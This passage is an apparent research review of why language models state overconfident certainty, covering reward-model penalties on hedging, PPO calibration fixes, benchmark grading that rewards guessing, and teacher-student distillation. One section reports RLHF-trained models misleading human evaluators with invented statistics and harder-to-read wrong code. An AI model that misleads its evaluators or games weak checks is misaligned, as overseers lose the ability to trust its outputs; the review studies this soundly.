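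In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for the same preference in existing data and found a bias against hedging but no bias in favour of emphatic certainty. They counted emphatic phrases ("I'm certain it's") and hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts slightly more often than emphatic ones.

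The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Making a reply more assertive usually means removing hedges, so a dislike of hedging could produce both results.

If raters liked emphasis, training would keep adding phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". If they only dislike hedging, training should remove the hedges and leave plain statements. Users, however, treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, but about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Removing hedges can therefore make a model sound much surer even if it never says it is sure, and discouraging emphatic phrases would not prevent this.

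A model can answer in words without mentioning its confidence, but any percentage below 100% expresses some doubt. People's dislike of doubt could therefore be enough to push stated confidence to the top of the scale when a model has to give a number.

The preference data can't show that raters dislike hedging itself, because hedged replies may also be worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, 53% of emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of hedged answers. A rater who took a hedge as a sign of error would therefore often have been correct.

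Hedges can also help the people who read them. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct, and the hedges had no significant effect on acceptance.

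Preferences can be collected without penalizing all hedging. The annotation prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) asks whether a reply's confidence matches its correctness, and it puts correct, confident replies in the same category as replies that specify exactly where they may be wrong.

### How reward models score doubt

Zhou and colleagues also tested the public reward model itself, a small model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it 183 questions about capital cities and replies using 30 common phrases. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

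These differences are much larger than those in the human data. In the usual training loss for a reward model, σ(a − b) is the probability that a rater prefers a reply with score a to one with score b. By that formula, raters would prefer a plain statement to a hedged one 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because short phrases about capitals differ from most of the training texts, but it suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate a slight preference.

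Zhou and colleagues found that when asked to express certainty, RLHF models used more emphatic phrases than hedges, whereas base models and those with only SFT did the opposite. Raters' preferences alone don't predict this shift towards emphasis, but the scores may also explain it, because a prompt that asks for an expression of certainty discourages plain statements, and emphatic statements score 2.68 points higher than hedged ones.

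This evidence came from one small reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the same OpenAssistant model and the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers without changing anything else. All five models scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong answers significantly more often than the reverse. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The penalty for hedging had therefore not disappeared by 2026, and differences in answer quality can't explain it, since hedging didn't change the content.

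Fein and colleagues removed much of the penalty on hedging without retraining the reward models. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for hedged and plain answers, then removed the component of its activations along that average difference. The penalty shrank in every model, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models judge replies, stayed at 70.1%.

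Reward models also tend to rate replies higher when they state high confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from the original RewardBench, which labels one reply in each pair as better. They added random confidence scores to the replies, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two versions of a reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even for replies labelled as worse. When the better reply had a low score and the worse reply a high one, the models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they did without the scores.

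The newer reward models reward confidence a little more selectively. Fein and colleagues labelled confidence "low", "medium" or "high" instead of giving a number, and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and close to zero for the OpenAssistant model. A model that always favoured "high" would show no correlation, so the scores the best models give depend partly on whether the confidence is justified.

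*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models and found that they favoured vague and jargon-heavy replies far more than people did, so a general preference for definite statements doesn't describe reward models well either. A vague reply can commit to very little without using hedging words. The result also shows that reward models can have biases their raters don't share, so correcting the raters might not be enough.

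### Whether training passes the bias on

A biased reward model can raise a language model's stated confidence only if training allows it. Leng and colleagues first compared two public models before and after preference tuning, asking each for a confidence score from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA. The scores were fairly spread out before tuning, but most were near the top afterward, whether the tuning used DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

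They then trained models themselves, which was a better test because they could vary the prompts and the reward. The table shows the ECE of the confidence that Llama 3 8B stated when it answered without reasoning first. In the column "PPO, asked for confidence", a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the ordinary reward model scored the number along with the answer. The ordinary PPO run had no such prompts. The last two columns show two fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C.

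| Test | Accuracy, all versions | SFT | PPO | PPO, asked for confidence | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10–12% | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (school science) | 87–91% | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72–77% | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 41–47% | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 48–51% | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
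| Professional subjects from MMLU | 48–50% | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but the table gives only limited support for that. For one of the two models they trained, ECE fell on four of the six tests and rose slightly on the other two. For the other model, Mistral 7B, it rose on five of the six, but by less than 0.02 each time.

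Asking the model for its confidence during training had a much clearer effect. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. Llama's ECE was 73% to 98% of its error rate after SFT and 73% to 100% after ordinary PPO. After PPO with confidence requests, it was at least 98% on every test, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its confidence was also little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The effect on Mistral was weaker but in the same direction on all six tests.

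This is the best evidence that a reward model's bias can raise stated confidence. However, the large effect appeared only when the training replies contained confidence scores, and ordinary preference tuning may include few such replies.

A more recent experiment found no rise in stated confidence in the standard case. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on a set of general requests. Their reward model was the RewardBench 2 leader that penalised hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Llama's average stated confidence still stayed at about 80%, and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones stayed at an AUROC of 0.72.

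Stated confidence rose only when Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty, which developers often use because reward models can favour long replies. The higher of two settings subtracted 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, so a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8 points. At that setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose to 84%. AUROC fell to 0.65, and accuracy on trivia questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%. The researchers interpret this as training pressure shifting from one flaw in the reward to another, because short replies have less room for hedges and the reward model already favours replies without them.

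The experiment shows that a reward model can score hedged answers lower without further training against that reward model raising stated confidence. It doesn't show that RLHF has no effect on a new model, because the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, and any rise from earlier preference tuning had already happened. The 4-point rise under the length penalty is small next to the 15-point fall in trivia accuracy.

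### Two ways to correct the reward

The first repair by Leng and colleagues, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. It uses four versions of each pair of replies, attaching a high or low confidence score to both the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected reply $y_l$. The added loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(R(y_w,\text{high}) - R(y_w,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(y_l,\text{low}) - R(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

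where $R$ is the reward model's score. The loss is low when high confidence earns more on the preferred reply and low confidence earns more on the rejected one. The language model then trains with the corrected reward model in the usual way.

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the reply and scores what remains. If that score is $\hat r$ and the running average of recent scores is $\bar r$, the new reward is

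$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average score is 1. A reply that scores 3 receives a reward of 4.6 if it states 90% confidence, but only 1.4 if it states 10%. A reply that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for replies that score above the average.

Averaged over the six tests in the table, ECE was 0.411 with ordinary PPO, 0.375 with PPO-M and 0.334 with PPO-C. Accuracy was similar, and so was the quality of general conversation: on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn replies, Llama scored 8.00 with PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Average AUROC hardly changed (0.55 with PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C), so the improvement in ECE came mostly from lower confidence in general. On GSM8K, even the PPO-C model stated roughly 90% confidence in direct answers that were right about 10% of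 the time.

Neither repair requires knowing which answers are correct, which makes them easier to apply but limits them. Both use the preferences in the reward model or its training data as a substitute for correctness. If raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer, the repairs train the model to state high confidence in it. The reward in PPO-C is also linear in $s$, so the best number to state is 100% for any reply that the model predicts will score above average, and 0% for any it predicts will score below.

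### When wrong answers become more convincing

Persuasive wrong answers are a problem for these repairs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People with experience in reading and answering questions then had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program.

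| Task and reward | People's error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

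People approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were barely more accurate. In the first setting, people did worse than someone guessing at random between the two answers. They did not seem to make less effort, since they used all of their time on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

The study measured how people judged the outputs, not how much confidence the models stated. In one example, the model opened its argument with "I think Answer B is right" both before and after RLHF. The later version was more convincing because it added invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. RLHF also made arguments for wrong answers more consistent and wrong programs harder to read. A model can therefore exploit raters' weaknesses without using more confident wording, so a measure based only on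 hedging words would miss much of the effect.

The programming result also makes it less clear how much human taste matters. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests. The reward did not include any human preference for confident wording, yet wrong programs still became more convincing. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often. How weak the check is seems to matter at least as much as who performs it.

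### Tests that make guessing pay

Benchmarks can encourage a related problem even when their grading is accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. They don't expect pretraining to eliminate errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests give that answer no more credit than a mistake.

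Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is better however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

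Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it answers every question, it can expect to get 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it says "I don't know" to the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |
| 9 points | −200 | 60 |

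A developer who compares the two models on an ordinary leaderboard would choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as a grader and can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains a mistake. They want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, because a model that does well on a separate honesty test can still score worse on all the others.

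*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts this argument and extends it to reward models, arguing that a model will learn to give detailed fabrications if the reward favours confidence and length over accuracy. But this combines two different incentives. A reward model that penalises hedging is scoring the wording of an answer. An ordinary test only checks whether the answer is right, so "Paris" and "Paris, but I'm only 55% sure" earn the same mark on it. Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it would state 95% confidence when it does answer.

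Guessing could still increase overconfidence indirectly. A model that stops saying "I don't know" gives more answers that are likely to be wrong, and if it states them plainly, they sound as certain as its other answers. Raters who dislike hedging could then reward the model for not expressing doubt. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support their argument with a proof and a survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect on a model.

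One objection to the remedy is that better search tools would make it unnecessary. Kalai and colleagues reply that guessing still improves a model's score whenever a search fails. Another objection is that errors are inevitable. They answer that a system could avoid them by looking up the answers to a fixed set of questions, using a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". They concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores differences in how serious an error is and how uncertain a model is. A penalty with one threshold tests whether the model's confidence is above or below that value, and only a range of thresholds would show whether the model is well calibrated.

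Some benchmarks already report how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for abstaining, but it reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Whether that changes developers' incentives depends on how much weight they give to calibration error.

### Rises that raters can't explain

Several increases in confidence don't depend on human preferences. The models that Leng and colleagues started from had received only supervised fine-tuning, yet they were already very overconfident. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B stated about 98% confidence in its direct answers, but only 12% of them were right. This training used no reward model, though raters could have influenced it indirectly if the example answers came from preference-tuned models.

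Models may also learn to sound certain from the text they are trained on. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in pretraining text and in four instruction datasets, including Tülu 3 and OpenHermes 2.5. Their frequency varied by subject and dataset. A model might therefore hedge less in some fields because people who write about those fields hedge less, regardless of what raters think of hedging.

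Rater taste also explains little about token probabilities. Raters see which letter a model chose in a multiple-choice question, but not whether the model gave that letter a probability of 60% or 99%. A dislike of the words "I'm not sure" therefore doesn't directly explain why the probability would rise. Yet token probabilities were less well calibrated after tuning in every pair of base and tuned models in the studies by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues.

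RLVR is the hardest case for this view to explain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's confidence, even though the only reward was for correct answers. A checker that compares the final result with a known solution gives the same reward whether the reply says "certainly" or "probably", so a preference for confident wording can't have caused the rise.

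## The view that models copy the certainty of better-informed teachers

Fine-tuning can raise stated confidence even when no rater has judged the answers. Another explanation for the increase is that the training answers usually come from a teacher with information the model lacks. The teacher may be a human expert, a larger model that has learned more facts, or, in some recent methods, a model with the correct solution in its prompt. On this view, the fine-tuned model learns to copy the teacher's certainty without gaining the teacher's information. This applies directly to stated confidence, which is hard to explain by label sharpness or reward optimisation.

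### Imitating an expert

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* applies this argument to human demonstrations. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator did, as in supervised fine-tuning on human answers. An expert rarely needs to ask a question or look something up, so a model that copies the expert does so just as rarely, even though it knows less and should ask more often.

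Let $h$ stand for whatever the expert knew and the model doesn't. The probability that the model learns to give a text $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing a text from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as if the guess were a known fact.

In the earlier example, a model can't tell apart 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 of which have the answer "yes". If an expert who knows all the answers adds "I'm 99% sure" to each one, a model that generalises perfectly learns to write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, but always adds "I'm 99% sure", as the expert did. Its token probabilities are calibrated, but its sampled answers are right only 52% of the time.

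Cross-entropy works as intended when it rewards the model for predicting an expert's "99% sure", but that figure doesn't measure the model's own chance of being right. Stated confidence could therefore rise without token probabilities becoming more concentrated. Proskurina and colleagues found something similar for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, where stated confidence rose by 41 points while entropy hardly changed. However, ordinary training answers seldom include a percentage, so the model would have to translate a confident tone into a high number.

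If the model instead knows more than the demonstrator, copying makes it too hesitant. This view therefore predicts that models will become underconfident in some subjects as they come to know more than the people who write their examples.

According to the post, reinforcement learning should help, since an agent that misjudges its own knowledge gets less reward. That is true if the agent can choose to look something up and doing so increases its reward. But a reward based only on whether answers are correct doesn't depend on the confidence a model states.

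Base models also imitate writers who know more than the models do, and according to the post, this problem already affected GPT-2 and GPT-3. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly reports that confident wrong predictions appear as soon as a model starts to learn facts in pretraining. Fine-tuning may add to the problem by narrowing the range of writers. Web text includes people who are guessing, arguing or asking for help, whereas most example answers in fine-tuning data come from people whose task was to give the right answer.

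### Training on facts the model lacks

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument about hallucination in a talk reported by The Decoder. Training a model to answer that Star Wars is science fiction teaches it to state what it has learned, provided it has already learned that fact. But if it has never learned the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer questions even when it hasn't learned the answer. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers.

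*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that during fine-tuning, models learn unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and hallucinate more as they learn the unknown facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They sorted training questions by how well the base version of Llama 2 7B could answer them, then changed only the target answers for the unfamiliar questions.

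They hypothesized that a model lowers its loss on unfamiliar questions by learning the best "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that best fits all of them. Results on MMLU matched this hypothesis. When the targets for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over four letters, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions approached 25% each. When half of the targets were B and half were C, the probabilities approached 50% for each of the two.

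On trivia questions without answer options, the targets also determined how the model responded to unfamiliar questions. If the targets were the true answers, it gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. If the targets for unfamiliar questions were "I don't know", it gave that answer instead. In a third version, the researchers used just as many "I don't know" targets but assigned them without regard to familiarity. The model then answered "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So adding doubt to the training answers teaches a model when to express it only if the doubt is attached to questions that are unfamiliar to that particular model.

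These results help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that training on known questions made token probabilities more overconfident than training on unknown ones. Training on unknown questions can still teach a model to make up answers, because a model that spreads probability evenly over many possible names gives a specific name every time it answers.

Kang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so random guessing among four options scored −1.75 points on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when the penalty for abstaining was also 3 points, and abstained when there was no penalty. This experiment supports the claim by Kalai and colleagues that grading "I don't know" like a mistake encourages guessing.

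### Sampled text and full probabilities

Schulman's expectation about models trained on ChatGPT's output was broadly right. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that such models wrote fluent, confident answers that were less factual than ChatGPT's. More training data brought their style closer to ChatGPT's, but training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did not improve their accuracy on a set of factual questions.

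However, a student could copy a confident style from a teacher that knew no more than the student did. To show that the difference in knowledge matters, an experiment would have to vary only what the teacher knows.

A student can also learn from "soft" targets, meaning the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text. Training then stops changing the student's probabilities once they match the teacher's.

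Suppose a teacher assigns a probability of 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no". A student that memorises one sampled answer ends up near 100% for that answer, while a student that memorises the teacher's probabilities (the soft target) ends up at 60% for "yes". If the student generalises over many sampled answers, training on samples and training on soft targets both lead to about 60%. Soft targets mainly protect against memorisation, as label smoothing does. Sampling the teacher at a temperature near zero, or keeping only its correct answers, removes uncertainty from the text before the student trains on it.

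*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) describes distillation from soft targets as an adaptive form of label smoothing, which should improve calibration and reduce overconfidence. It adds that lowering the teacher's temperature concentrates the targets' probability on a single answer.

A teacher that is sure of every answer doesn't necessarily make the student's token probabilities overconfident. If the right answer is "yes" for 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the teacher assigns 99% probability to the right answer each time, its soft targets for "yes" average 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%. A student that can't tell the questions apart learns that average. In experiments in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), on-policy distillation from a larger teacher gave the most useful token-probability signal before reasoning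 began.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that matching a teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. The teacher's probabilities may themselves be wrong, and a student may match them more closely than it matches the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher assigns its answers 95% probability and is right 80% of the time, it is overconfident by 15 points. A student that also assigns 95% but is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 25 points.

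Soft targets also do little to calibrate stated confidence. If a teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to writing "95% sure" regardless of the question, the student learns to do the same.

### A teacher that has the solution

On-policy self-distillation makes it possible to vary the teacher's information, because one model plays both parts. As the student, it receives only the question $x$. As the teacher, it also receives extra context $z$, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer $y$, and training moves its token probabilities towards those that the teacher gives for the same text. The loss is

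$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's next-token probabilities. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, had models end every answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The loss then covers the confidence as well as the answer, so the student learns to match the confidence of a teacher that has the solution. They support this argument with three propositions.

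The information gap limits what the student can learn. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability of a correct answer given the question $x$ alone, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the probability given the extra context $z$ as well. If the context carries information about correctness, no function of $x$ alone can reproduce $\mu_T$. The student minimizes expected squared error by predicting $\mu(x)$, which leaves an error of $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T \mid x)]$.

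The entropy proposition says that extra context makes the teacher's answers less varied. If $A$ is the answer with its reasoning, then

$$H(A \mid x, z) = H(A \mid x) - I(A; z \mid x)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is the information that the context provides about the answer. The selection proposition adds that developers choose contexts that help, such as correct solutions. Averaged over those contexts, $\mu_T$ is higher than $\mu$, so the teacher's success rate is too optimistic a target for the student.

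Suppose the right answer to a kind of question is A 60% of the time and B otherwise, and a student that can't tell the cases apart always answers A. A teacher with the solution can give the student's answer a probability of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. The student's best estimate of its chance of being right is always 0.6, which has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The entropy of the right answer is 0.97 bits given only the question, and zero given the solution. If the teacher uses the solution to write its own answers, it is right 100% of the time, 40 percentage points more than the student.

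The propositions show that the teacher's confidence is a poor target, but they don't prove that the student becomes overconfident. The information gap alone doesn't bias the student, since its best estimate is its own success rate. Because the teacher scores text that the student wrote, a teacher that used the solution well would give low stated confidence a higher score when the student's answer is wrong.

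Lower entropy can sharpen the student's probabilities, but how much depends on the loss. In the example, suppose the teacher assigns the right answer a probability of 99% each time. The loss above is lowest when the student's log-odds equal the average of the teacher's, which is 0.6 × 4.6 − 0.4 × 4.6 = 0.92. The student then gives A 71% instead of 60%. With a teacher at 99.99%, it gives A 86%. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student, which is lowest when the student gives A about 60%.

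The teacher might also favour high numbers for a simpler reason. In a prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the example solution shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher can copy that number without judging anything. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out more generally that extra context changes how a teacher behaves as well as what it knows. Giving the teacher the solution without a confidence score would separate the effect of copying the score from the effect of knowing the solution.

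### How much confidence rose

Zhang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool. They used two forms of self-distillation, SDFT and SDPO. In SDFT, the teacher's context contains a reference solution from the dataset, while in SDPO it can contain one of the model's own successful attempts. Each cell gives mean stated confidence, then accuracy.

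| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | 89.7%, 31.0% | 97.2%, 49.1% | 93.5%, 80.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, tool use | 97.1%, 64.7% | 99.6%, 67.6% | 97.3%, 66.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 83.1%, 33.8% | 88.2%, 45.2% | 94.9%, 63.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 91.1%, 54.4% | 98.1%, 67.6% | 98.5%, 68.0% |

Confidence rose after distillation in all eight of the paper's comparisons, by about 6 points on average, but accuracy rose by about 17, so the gap between them shrank every time. For Qwen on chemistry, SDFT reduced the gap from 58.7 to 48.1 points. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the confidence gap. They show that distillation improved the models' answers but left the models very overconfident.

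Confidence started between 83% and 97%, so it had little room to rise. The experiment therefore can't show how large the effect would be on a less confident model, or explain how these models became so confident in the first place.

Tests on the task a model had not trained on are more favourable to the paper's argument, because accuracy improved little or not at all. After SDFT, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened in all four cases, though by less than one point in three. In the clearest case, Olmo trained on tool use and took the chemistry test. Its confidence rose from 83% to 90% while its accuracy fell from 34% to 33%.

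A comparison with GRPO, which uses no teacher, suggests that the extra context wasn't the main cause of the remaining overconfidence. The ECE of stated confidence averaged 83% of the error rate after GRPO and 86% after SDPO, with ranges of 66% to 91% and 77% to 98%, respectively. A model that was always certain would be at 100%.

The paper also describes a "scaling law of miscalibration", according to which more capable models remain overconfident. In its chemistry results, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with average stated confidence of 99.7% and accuracy of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were clear exceptions. Claude's average stated confidence and accuracy were both 83.8%, while GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, with average stated confidence of 60.8% and accuracy of 63.3%.

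### The loss of doubt during reasoning

There is stronger evidence that extra context changes how a model writes. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems with different amounts of help. They counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The last column of the table shows these counts divided by answer length.

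| Extra context | Correct | Length in tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer written earlier with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the model expressed doubt roughly a third as often for the same amount of text. The short solution raised accuracy by 48 points but barely changed how often the model expressed doubt. Evidently, the model needed reasoning it could follow, not just the answer, before it expressed much less doubt.

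Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written those answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution. Length could account for part of the difference, since the unaided answers were about six times as long.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) suppressed expressions of doubt more directly. It trained each model on 800 of the model's own correct answers, written without such expressions. One model's accuracy on the same competition then fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and another's fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these are drops of two and four problems.

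On-policy training had a similar effect. SDPO with the full solution removed many expressions of doubt from the 7-billion-parameter model and lowered its competition accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO slightly increased both expressions of doubt and accuracy. When Kim and colleagues penalised the ten doubt words during GRPO, performance also fell, though by less than with SDPO. Updating the teacher along with the student removed even more doubt, because the teacher also became more confident.

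Losing these words doesn't always hurt performance. On chemistry questions of six recurring types, self-distillation shortened the answers and improved accuracy faster than GRPO did. Doubt matters more when a model faces unfamiliar problems and has to notice its own mistakes. A student that has learned to write like a teacher that was given the solution is then less likely to stop and check its work. The experiments did not measure stated confidence, but stated confidence could also rise if models base it on their reasoning.

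### Replacing the confidence in the target

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the teacher's help with the answer but not its confidence. In their method, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), the student attempts each training question eight times, and the share of correct attempts is its success rate. Five correct attempts, for example, give a rate of 0.625. The method replaces the confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's context with this rate, then trains as usual. The table shows the resulting confidence gaps in percentage points.

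| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | +58.7 | +48.1 | −11.8 | +12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, tool use | +32.4 | +32.0 | −0.7 | +31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | +49.3 | +43.0 | +8.1 | +31.9 | +22.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | +36.7 | +30.5 | +17.0 | +30.5 | +11.0 |

CaOPD brought the gap closer to zero in all eight cases and never lowered accuracy by more than half a point. It also lowered ECE in all eight, though less than the gaps suggest. For Qwen on tool use with SDFT, the gap was −0.7 points but ECE was 0.228, because opposite errors cancelled in the gap.

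With CaOPD, right answers also received strictly higher confidence than wrong ones more often. The measure used for this resembles AUROC but gives no credit for ties, so a model that always states 100% scores zero. Qwen's score on tool use rose from 0.085 with SDFT to 0.555 with CaOPD. Much of that improvement may come from more varied confidence values alone, since random values with few ties would score almost 0.5.

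All four Qwen versions became underconfident. The gap was largest on chemistry with SDFT, where Qwen stated 38.2% confidence and was right 50.0% of the time. One possible reason for the underconfidence is that the training attempts used a temperature of 1 and the tests used 0.6. If Qwen is more accurate at the lower temperature, the success rates measured in training underestimated its test accuracy. Olmo was even more underconfident when it trained on chemistry and then on tool use, stating 42.7% confidence on the tool task with an accuracy of 67.6%. Its Brier score was worse than with ordinary SDFT (0.331 against 0.294).

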